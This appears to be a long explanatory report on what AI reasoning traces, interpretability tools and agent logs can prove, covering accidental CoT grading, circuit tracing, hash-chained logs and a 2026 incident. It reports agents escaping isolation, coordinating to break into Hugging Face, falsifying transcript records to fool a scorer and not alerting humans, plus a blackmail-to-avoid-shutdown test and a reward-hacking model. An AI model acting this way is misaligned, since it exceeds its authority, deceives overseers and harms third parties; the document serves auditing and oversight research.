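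OpenAI has a policy against letting graders score reasoning traces during reinforcement learning, but in May 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally broken it. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that an automated check found graders with access to traces in the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it said it would keep the policy. Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8 percent of traces to the reward function, affecting Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

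Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also reviewed OpenAI's evidence before publication. Its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI and estimates that the investigation removed about 80 percent of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for the checks to detect. The grader involved scored 1.5 percent of attempts in part of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. If 0.1 percent of those attempts had reasoning traces that mentioned a worrying goal, and the grader marked down only these, it would have penalised about 15 attempts in a million. In a large enough training run, that might still teach a model to leave such goals out of its traces without changing its monitorability score. The reviewer puts the chance of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3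 percent.

To narrow this down, an outsider would need to know how much reinforcement learning the model went through, but OpenAI treats that as commercially sensitive. The reviewer adds that the published evidence would not convince anyone who suspected the company of reporting selectively. The value of a trace as evidence depends on how the developer trained the model, so a court that reads a reassuring trace may also need the training records to check whether graders rewarded reassuring text during training.

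In September 2026, OpenAI called preserving monitorability a core goal of its research, but its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What a trace is worth as evidence

A written plan to do something wrong is stronger evidence of wrongdoing than the absence of one is of innocence. Suppose a plan to cheat appears in 30 percent of the attempts where a model cheats and in 1 percent of honest attempts, because the model sometimes considers cheating and then decides against it. Finding a plan multiplies the odds of cheating by 30. Finding none multiplies them by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.7, which is a much smaller change.

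The hint experiments give the parent a rough idea of how much to infer from a trace that doesn't mention attention problems. Before reading it, the parent might think there is a 50 percent chance that the ADHD entry shaped the advice. If traces acknowledge such an influence 35.5 percent of the time, as they did with the hint about a previous conversation, the probability falls to about 39 percent. With the 89.9 percent rate of the best model in Young's test, it would fall to about 9 percent. If traces mention the entry as rarely as they mentioned the patient's sex in the thyroid cases, it would hardly fall at all. Nobody has published the rate for stored memories in a commercial assistant, so the parent can't tell which of these applies.

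A mention of the entry in the trace is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that the entry influenced the decision. Bürger and colleagues found that models often list all the patient's details at the start of a trace and never use some of them. If such a list included "The user has difficulty concentrating", it would prove that the model had received this information, from the entry or from somewhere else. "So shorter tasks would suit them" would be better evidence of influence, and a good reason to run the comparison with the entry removed.

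Korbak and colleagues warn against treating a harmless-looking trace as strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the harmful part without writing it down. A company that answers a complaint with such a trace has shown little about why its system acted that way. An incriminating trace needs checking too, since models can write down plans they never carry out, but it gives investigators something specific to check. If the trace proposes skipping the tests, they can check the code to see whether the tests still run.

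## Can researchers read a decision from inside the model?

If a memory entry shaped the advice, it must have changed some computation inside the model, even if the trace leaves the entry out. Interpretability researchers try to find that computation and test its effect on the answer.

### Features, circuits and interventions

As a language model processes text, each layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. A single activation rarely means much by itself, because one neuron takes part in many unrelated tasks. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this happens because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

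Researchers therefore look for patterns across many numbers. They treat the list as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that tracks a concept, such as Texas or rhyming with "it". The further the point lies in that direction, the more active the feature is. A circuit is a set of features that influence one another as the model produces an output.

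Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models at the time. When asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. The model also used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

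Activity in the Texas features doesn't prove that the answer depends on them. They might become active whenever a text mentions Dallas and have no effect on the answer. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, without changing the prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features, it named the capitals of other states. This test follows the same logic as deleting a memory and asking again, except that the researchers remove a step in the computation instead of a sentence in the context.

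The researchers ran a similar test on a medical question. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but the model's features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's top suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder that the model had also represented.

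### How a model added 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Lindsey and colleagues found that it used two paths at once. In the first, which approximated the sum, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, which dealt only with the last digits, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

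The researchers then asked the model how it had reached its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the standard school method. The researchers found no sign of this procedure in their analysis. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its circuits for adding developed through a different process during training. Someone who read only the reply would have no reason to doubt it, since the arithmetic is correct.

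The same last-digit feature was active in texts that don't look like addition, including a table of astronomical measurements and a list of journal citations. In one citation, the model predicted the publication year from the volume number and the journal's founding year. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Someone who had seen this feature only in citations might have labelled it "publication dates". A feature's label is a person's interpretation of the examples that activate it, so an expert who tells a court that "the ADHD feature was active" should expect questions about what else activates it.

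### What circuit tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues traced these circuits in a replacement model, not in Claude itself. To build it, they trained a second network, with 30 million features, to imitate the parts of Claude that process information within each token, and combined it with the rest of Claude. The replacement model is easier to interpret but less accurate, so for each prompt the researchers add the difference from Claude back as error terms, which makes the results match Claude's. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes the same correction. Nobody can interpret the error terms, but they show how much of the computation remains unexplained.

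The replacement model also copies Claude's attention patterns unchanged. Attention moves information from one token to another, which is how a stored entry can affect advice written hundreds of tokens later. Circuit tracing can show that the advice drew on the entry, but not why the model attended to the entry.

A replacement model might also reach the right answer by a different route than the original model does. The researchers therefore treat each circuit as a hypothesis and test it by intervening in Claude. They regard the effect on Claude's output as the most important check.

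The researchers estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these show only a small fraction of what the model was doing. When the method works, researchers can usually understand the overall picture within one or two hours, but they still have to test it. In the medical examples, that work explains why the model chose one token. The parent's advice might be several hundred tokens long, so an investigator would have to decide which words matter.

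### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic published a cheaper way to read activations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It gives a ranked list of words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

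Here h_ℓ,t is the activation in layer ℓ at token t, and h_final,t′ is the activation in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first shifts the second. Averaging over a thousand prompts separates what an activation generally disposes the model to say from its role in one particular sentence. The word list then comes from

readout = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

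W, the model's own last step, turns an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The function norm adjusts the scale, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout from its middle layers contains "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word has its own direction in activation space, which let the researchers swap the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation without changing anything else. The model's answer then changed from 8 to 6.

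Usually only about 25 of these word directions are active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that these directions make up. The J-space never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in activations, but it had a large effect on answers that needed an unspoken intermediate step.

| Change inside the model | Trials in which the new answer matched the change |
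|---|---|
| Swap the unspoken step in a two-step question | 54% with Haiku 4.5; 70% with Sonnet 4.5; 70% with Opus 4.5 |
| Swap the subject, such as France for China, in 16 kinds of question | 76 of 192, or 101 of 192 at double strength |
| Swap only the J-space part of the unspoken step | 61% |
| Swap only the remainder of that step's representation | 28%, or 6% if the step could not re-enter the J-space |

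The title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain posts it to a shared workspace that many processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space does a similar job, but take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model and likewise states that the results don't settle the question of experience. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that Anthropic's report was still changing during their discussions with one of its researchers, partly in response to their questions.

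Many tasks bypass this workspace, the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readout about equally often in both tasks, so a word can appear in the readout without affecting the answer.

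The model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readout. When it continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in the right place although the readout showed no character count. Numbers appeared when someone asked for the count. Gurnee and colleagues describe tasks that bypass the J-space, including one-step recall of a fact, as automatic. The easy step from the ADHD entry to advice about short blocks might be just as automatic, so the entry could shape the advice without "attention" or "distraction" appearing in the readout.

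### Sentences instead of word lists

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens shows which concepts are present, but not how the model connects them. The mistake in the parent's case was entirely about who has the symptoms, and a list containing "ADHD", "child" and "parent" wouldn't show that. Other methods produce full sentences.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to turn an activation h into a short text. The other sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation, giving ĥ. Training rewards the pair when ĥ is close to h, and the researchers score the result as

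FVE = 1 − (average squared error of ĥ) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the mean. The systems scored 0.6 to 0.8. The texts also revealed user traits that could be inferred from the context, such as gender or occupation, so the method could in principle reveal that a model had assumed a user had attention problems.

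A description can score well without being true. In ordinary training, the two copies first learn from descriptions written by Claude. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, an outside test on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, compared a system trained this way with one trained on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. The second system reconstructed activations almost as well, with an FVE of 0.68 against 0.70, although 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible given the text the model had read. Even in the normally trained system, only 7.6 percent of claims were plausible.

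The false descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough to rebuild much of the activation. Larger models do better. According to the same post, Anthropic's system for Claude Opus 4.6 produced plausible claims about the theme 64 percent of the time, about people or things 28 percent of the time, and about details 24 percent of the time. A sentence such as "the user's child has ADHD symptoms" may therefore be right about the theme but wrong about the person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading these descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

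An activation oracle is a model that learns to answer questions about another model's activations, so an investigator could ask one whether the user has ADHD. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that its oracles matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing tests. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that fine-tuning (further training) can give oracles blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's "no" might reflect its own training rather than the activations. An oracle's stated confidence is little help, because *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) found that it can fail to reflect the uncertainty in the oracle's own activations.

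### Can a model report its own state?

Reading a decision would be simpler if the assistant could report its own activations. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in it and asked what it detected. They had implanted nothing, but when they started its reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant". The report wasn't entirely random, because "elephant" had already appeared in the J-space while the model was reading the question. When the researchers added the direction for another word there, such as "lightning", the model named that word in most trials.

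They then looked for the parts of the model that carry J-space contents from the question to the answer. The model named the implanted concept 54 percent of the time with these parts working, and 9 percent with them switched off. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen parts didn't lower the rate. A model's report can therefore depend on its internal state. But 54 percent is low, given that the researchers had deliberately strengthened the concept and told the model to look for one. The "elephant" reply also shows that a model can confidently name a thought nobody implanted.

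In another experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between goals such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, then started a new answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, yet in 88 percent of cases the model went on to argue for that option. If the parent asks the assistant to justify its advice, it may likewise defend it without reporting what led to it.

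### Measuring the ADHD entry's effect

An investigator would need the exact context of the productivity request, the weights of the model that answered it, and tools fitted to that model. Outsiders can do some of this work on open-weight models. They can use *circuit-tracer*, a public software package, to find and change features if someone has already trained the interpretable components for that model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations have replicated and extended circuit tracing. For a closed model, an outside expert needs the provider's cooperation or a legal right of access.

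With this access, the investigator could suppress the concept of attention problems while the model writes, and count how many answers still treat the user as having them, both with and without the entry. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of answers that assume attention problems with and without the entry, and let q₁ and q₀ be the same shares when the concept is suppressed. The part of the entry's effect that depends on the concept is

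1 − (q₁ − q₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

In the earlier example, the entry raised the share from 0.15 to 0.70. Suppose suppressing the concept lowers these figures to 0.10 and 0.20. The entry's effect falls from 0.55 to 0.10, so about 82 percent of the effect depended on the concept. The investigator should also suppress unrelated concepts just as strongly, because any large change to the activations might disrupt the advice.

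The comparison with and without the entry had already shown that the entry influenced the advice, and the internal measurement shows how. This would matter if the parent complained that the assistant had treated them as having a medical condition, and the provider replied that the entry had only made the advice more cautious. The measurement could also help when two entries overlap, because suppressing the concept may block the effect of both. For most complaints, the comparison with and without the entry takes less work and is easier to explain to a court.

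Neither test can show with certainty why the model wrote one particular answer, because both measure how often the advice changes over many runs. An investigator who had the original random choices as well as the context could rerun that answer exactly, then suppress the concept and see whether the words change. But the result would depend on how strongly the investigator suppressed the concept, and the suppression could disturb other parts of the computation.

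### From individual complaints to audits

Some researchers expect interpretability to become audit evidence, and it has already helped to find problems in models. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, texts generated from the model's activations suggested that it suspected the user wasn't a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They could check the data directly, so their conclusion didn't rest on the generated texts.

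Internal measurements can also show that an ordinary test was misleading. Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid shutdown. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout. When the researchers suppressed these and related words, the model wrote that it was being tested in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. An auditor who knew only the first result would have been too confident that the model wouldn't blackmail someone in a real situation. The model still declined in the great majority of runs, often because it considered blackmail wrong.

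The J-lens also detected signs of a hidden goal in a model that researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even for unrelated questions, such as what 17 times 23 is, but never in those of a comparison model without the goal. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew what the goal was. An auditor who didn't know would have to recognise the suspicious words among many ordinary ones.

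The case for caution comes largely from the same researchers. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important computations, so finding no problem should reduce suspicion only slightly. For example, if a method detected a fault in a quarter of the models that have it and never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would lower a 50 percent suspicion only to about 43 percent. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough, because a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it.

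On this evidence, auditors can already use internal measurements as leads to training data or behaviour that someone can check by other means. The measurements are much weaker as proof that a system is safe, or that a particular entry did or didn't shape a particular answer.

Their value may also change with training. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" then appeared more often in the J-space, even when nobody asked for a reflection. The model's average dishonesty score on one test also fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers suppressed those words, the score rose to 0.22, so the words were helping to make the model more honest. But the experiment shows that a developer can change what the lens displays. An auditor who finds reassuring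 words there would need to run the same suppression test before giving the developer credit for them.

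## What can a log of an agent's actions prove after a failure?

Measuring the ADHD entry's effect, either inside the model or by rerunning it, requires a record made at the time. Records matter even more when a system acts as well as advises. An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as searching files, sending emails or making payments, with little human direction. By the time anyone notices a mistake, the agent may have taken hundreds of further steps.

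### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines visibility as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them. It distinguishes visibility from explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular output. The paper assesses three ways of getting this information about use.

An agent identifier lets other people or programs recognize that they are dealing with an AI agent, and possibly which one. It might be a watermark in an image or a line in the request that an agent sends to a booking site. Its designers must decide which outputs carry it, who can see it and whether it identifies one particular agent. It can also link to an "agent card", which describes the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. If a regulator hears that an agent is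 running financial scams and the transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can find the matching card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as they happen, usually with another program that can flag or block them. It doesn't require storing the actions. But the monitor has to detect a problem immediately, so it works best for clear rules such as a spending limit. Some problems are visible only across several agents, such as possible collusion when many of them raise prices in step.

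Activity logs can come from the deployer or from the company whose tool the agent uses. Chan and colleagues expect the deployer's log to show more about how the tool affected the agent, and the tool company's to show more about the tool's own impact. They also argue that some logs should outlast the agent, because harm may appear late or a user may start a new agent with the old one's memory.

Logging agents' actions can also reduce their users' privacy. If agents handle someone's shopping, banking and letters, information about the agents is almost the same as information about the person. Chan and colleagues worry that governments or deployers could use it for surveillance, which would be easier than watching people directly because the activity passes through a few deployers. They propose giving each party only as many records, and as much detail, as it needs, and requiring investigators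 to show a compelling need for records that identify a user.

Chan and colleagues also worry about concentrated power. People can run agents on their own or rented computers, without a deployer that could keep a log. To cover these agents, cloud companies could require large customers to prove they use visibility measures, or banks could turn away any agent without an identifier from a trusted deployer. But a handful of cloud companies dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. And if banks accepted only certain deployers' agents, people would have to accept those deployers' terms, including excessive logging. Chan and colleagues don't call for adopting any of the measures immediately. They suggest trying voluntary standards first, with free software for adding identifiers, and perhaps requiring identifiers only for high-risk tools.

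### A refund wrongly refused

In an invented log, a customer asks an online shop on 1 June 2026 to take back a pair of headphones, and the shop's support agent refuses.

| No. | Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | Session opens | Model build 5.2; shop instructions version 31; the head of customer service lets this agent grant or refuse refunds up to €100 |
| 2 | 14:02:11 | Customer's message | Asks to return the headphones from order 7714 |
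| 3 | 14:02:13 | Memory retrieval | "Returns close after 14 days" (saved 9 January); "Customer has returned four items this year" (saved 20 April) |
| 4 | 14:02:15 | Tool call: order lookup | Result: delivery on 12 May, price €60 |
| 5 | 14:02:17 | Tool call: returns policy | Result: refund within 30 days of delivery |
| 6 | 14:02:21 | Tool call: close request | Refusal, reason code "return period over"; result: success |
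| 7 | 14:02:22 | Reply to customer | The return period has ended |
| 8 | 14:02:22 | Human approval | None; the shop requires it only above €100 |

The customer asked for a refund 20 days after delivery, so the refusal was wrong. If the log is accurate, it proves that the agent received the 30-day rule four seconds before it refused, so the shop can't claim that the policy page was down. It also proves that the model had the right date and the right rule, along with an outdated memory that contradicted the rule. Finally, it proves that nobody at the shop approved this refusal, but that the head of customer service had authorized the agent to refuse refunds without asking.

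The log doesn't prove why the agent refused. The old 14-day entry may have overridden the current rule, or the agent may have miscounted the days. The entry about four returns may also have made the agent more likely to refuse, in which case the reason code was only a plausible label. The agent chose that code itself, so it isn't independent evidence. A logged reasoning trace would be a useful lead but not proof, since traces often omit factors that influenced an answer. An investigator can test these explanations by rerunning the agent with the model build, instructions, memories and tool results recorded in the log.

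Without the retrieved memories, the log would show only a correct date, a correct rule and a wrong refusal. An investigator would probably blame the model's arithmetic and complain to its provider, while the outdated entry stayed in the memory store and affected the next customer. Checking the memory store might not help, because the shop may have changed the entry since June. Nobody could tell whether the model had seen the 14-day rule, and nobody could run the comparison that would show whether the rule affected the refusal.

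Suppose instead that the log includes the memories but not the authorisation. The investigator could still find out what went wrong, but not who should answer for it. Perhaps the head of customer service allowed the agent to refuse refunds. Perhaps the agent was only supposed to collect details for a human, and an engineer gave it the refusal tool by mistake. Or another agent, such as one that screens for fraud, may have passed on the case with an order to refuse it. The log would still show that nobody approved the refusal, but not whether this agent had permission to make it.

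### Making later edits visible

The shop keeps this log and may also have to pay, so it has a motive to rewrite it. A cryptographic commitment that the shop lodges with an outsider each day would expose later changes, and a common way to make one is to chain the records together:

1. A hash function turns record 1 into a short string, h₁. The same text always gives the same string, and in practice nobody can find a different text that gives it too.
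2. The system attaches h₁ to record 2 and hashes the two together to get h₂.
3. It does the same for every later record, so that hₙ = H(rₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁), where rₙ is the text of record n and ‖ means "joined to".
4. At the end of the day, the shop sends the last hash to someone outside, such as an auditor.
5. To check the log, the auditor recalculates every hash from record 1 onwards and compares the last one with the copy received that day.

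Suppose the shop removes the 14-day entry from record 3 to hide the fact that it had left an outdated rule in memory. The altered record gives a different h₃, which no longer matches the one attached to record 4. The shop controls the log, so it can recalculate every hash from h₃ to h₈ and make the chain consistent again. But the new h₈ will differ from the auditor's copy. Without that copy, the chain protects the log only against someone who can change one record but not the ones after it. The copy also reveals whether anyone has cut records off the end, which the chain alone can't show because the shortened version is still valid.

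The shop can still rewrite the log undetected before it sends the hash. It has almost ten hours to change the 14:02 entry if it sends a hash at midnight, but less than a minute if it sends one every minute.

A more serious limit is that the chain can't reveal events that were never logged. Suppose a supervisor sent the agent the instruction "refuse all returns today" at 14:02:19, through a channel that the log didn't cover. Record 6 would follow record 5 without a gap. The chain also doesn't guarantee that a record is true. If the order system had returned the wrong delivery date, the chain would preserve the wrong date.

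Finding missing events takes a second record, preferably one that somebody else keeps. An auditor could collect 100 refusal emails from customers and look for each refusal in the shop's log. If 3 percent of all refusals were missing from the log, the chance of finding all 100 would be

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If all 100 are there, the share of missing refusals is probably below 3 percent, provided the emails are a random sample. The separate logs that Chan and colleagues want tool companies to keep would allow the same kind of check.

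### Seventy thousand messages

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had meant to isolate the agents from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents reached the internet anyway and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

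OpenAI gave three outside investigators access to its records for a total of six days. Two of them work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research. They describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had also intended to keep the agents apart, but the agents had turned an internal software store into a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning.

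They could establish much of the sequence from these. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 10 July, an agent shared working Hugging Face login credentials, and the next day hundreds of agents dropped other work to join the attack.

The records also showed that the agents were exceeding their authority and that at least some recognised this. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators checked a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none had done so.

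It was harder to establish which agent had done what. The agents chose their own names on the board, and at first the investigators weren't sure that each name always belonged to the same agent. The agents had this problem too. On 13 July, one admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action. Some then began signing their messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day at least 19 had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but nothing tied the key to a known agent. OpenAI could have provided that link by assigning identifiers at the start, of the kind Chan and colleagues propose. The investigators eventually solved most of the problem by using a fuller set of transcripts to trace messages to the agents that had written them.

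When a log is too long for people to read, its value as evidence depends partly on the reliability of the system that reads it for them. At one minute each, reading 70,000 messages and files would take about 1,170 hours, not counting the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had deliberately misled them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

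### What the records left open

To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts came from the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. But many transcripts had gaps, so the transcripts captured only a little over 90 percent of the activity itself. They also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

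In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had made the system record a command or its result falsely. The agents hoped to fool the automated scorer, which they believed would check their transcripts for cheating. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, though they may have missed subtler ones. A hash chain wouldn't have revealed this, because the records were already false when the system wrote them.

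OpenAI's report states that none of the tampering the company observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. These statements can both be true if the graders and monitors read logs other than those transcripts.

By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had deleted or edited messages, but they couldn't rule it out. If OpenAI had sent a daily hash of the board to a separate system, the investigators could have checked whether the messages from 8 to 13 July were unchanged.

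At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which one or why. If so, finding the cause would have required a log of the system that started and stopped the agents, rather than the agents' transcripts.

The two August reports also disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI concludes that they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks, the explanation Fortune (2026) had given in July. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had an AI agent classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When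 it had to choose a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail, and they note that the two motives are often hard to separate.

So even with the agents' reasoning in the log, it remained partly unclear why the agents broke in, and the remedy depends on the reason. Keeping solutions out of reach would help if the agents wanted solutions, but if they wanted to understand the scorer, they would still have had a reason to break in somewhere else. They were probably wrong about the scorer. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI never ran the check that the agents feared, and the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had worked out on the first night. The agents' records contain their beliefs about the scorer, but the investigators needed to know how OpenAI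 had set up the test to check them.

### From record to response

OpenAI had evidence of the agents' behaviour long before the attack. Its report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message asking other agents for help |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
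| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to a test whose agents use a message board, and on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | Another alert follows an outage; OpenAI takes the software store offline and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it |
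| 19 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack, and the responders found the message board. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand why it mattered that agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a response sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

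The connection on 20 July came from comparing OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on another company's platform, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of reasoning traces. It claims that the current system would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though this is easier to claim now that the company knows what to look for. OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This change to the response procedure deals more directly with what went wrong in June.

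The delays were longer in the 2026 incident involving Australia's Medicare portal. The access took place on 18 June, discovery came in August, and notification followed on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Discovery therefore took 44 to 74 days, and notification another 10 to 40. Better logging could help to date such an access afterwards, but it speeds up discovery only if someone checks the log. It speeds up notification only if those who find the problem tell the people affected, who have no reason to ask for the log until then.

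## Do people judge AI systems better when they can see more?

Someone who reads a log, a memory page or a reasoning trace may still draw the wrong conclusion. Experiments can test how well people judge a system from what they see, usually by measuring calibrated reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Calibrated reliance is close to O'Neill's well-placed trust, but it concerns people's behaviour rather than their feelings.

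### Counting right and wrong decisions

Suppose an employee at the online shop from the refund case approves or overrules each of the agent's recommendations. The agent can only recommend granting or refusing a refund, so overruling a wrong recommendation always gives the right result. The agent is right in 80 of every 100 cases. The shop then adds a panel that explains each recommendation in a few confident sentences.

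| In 100 cases | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Employee accepts right advice | 60 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Employee accepts wrong advice | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Employee follows the agent | 70 | 86 |
| Correct decisions | 60 + 10 = 70 | 68 + 2 = 70 |

The employee makes the same number of correct decisions with the panel as without it, gaining eight by accepting more good advice and losing eight by accepting more bad advice. The shop might still call the panel a success, because the employee follows the agent more often and would probably report trusting it more.

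Let p be the share of advice that is right, a the rate at which people accept right advice, and w the rate at which they accept wrong advice. For decisions with two options,

share of correct decisions = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − w)

An employee who accepted every recommendation would be right 80 percent of the time, which is better than either column. When advice is usually right, a display can therefore improve decisions just by making people accept more of it. If it raised both acceptance rates by ten points, the employee would gain eight correct decisions out of 100 and lose two, without getting any better at telling good advice from bad. That skill can be measured by subtracting w, the acceptance rate for wrong advice, from a, the rate for right advice. In the example, the difference falls from 25 points to minus 5.

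### Apartments and beer reviews

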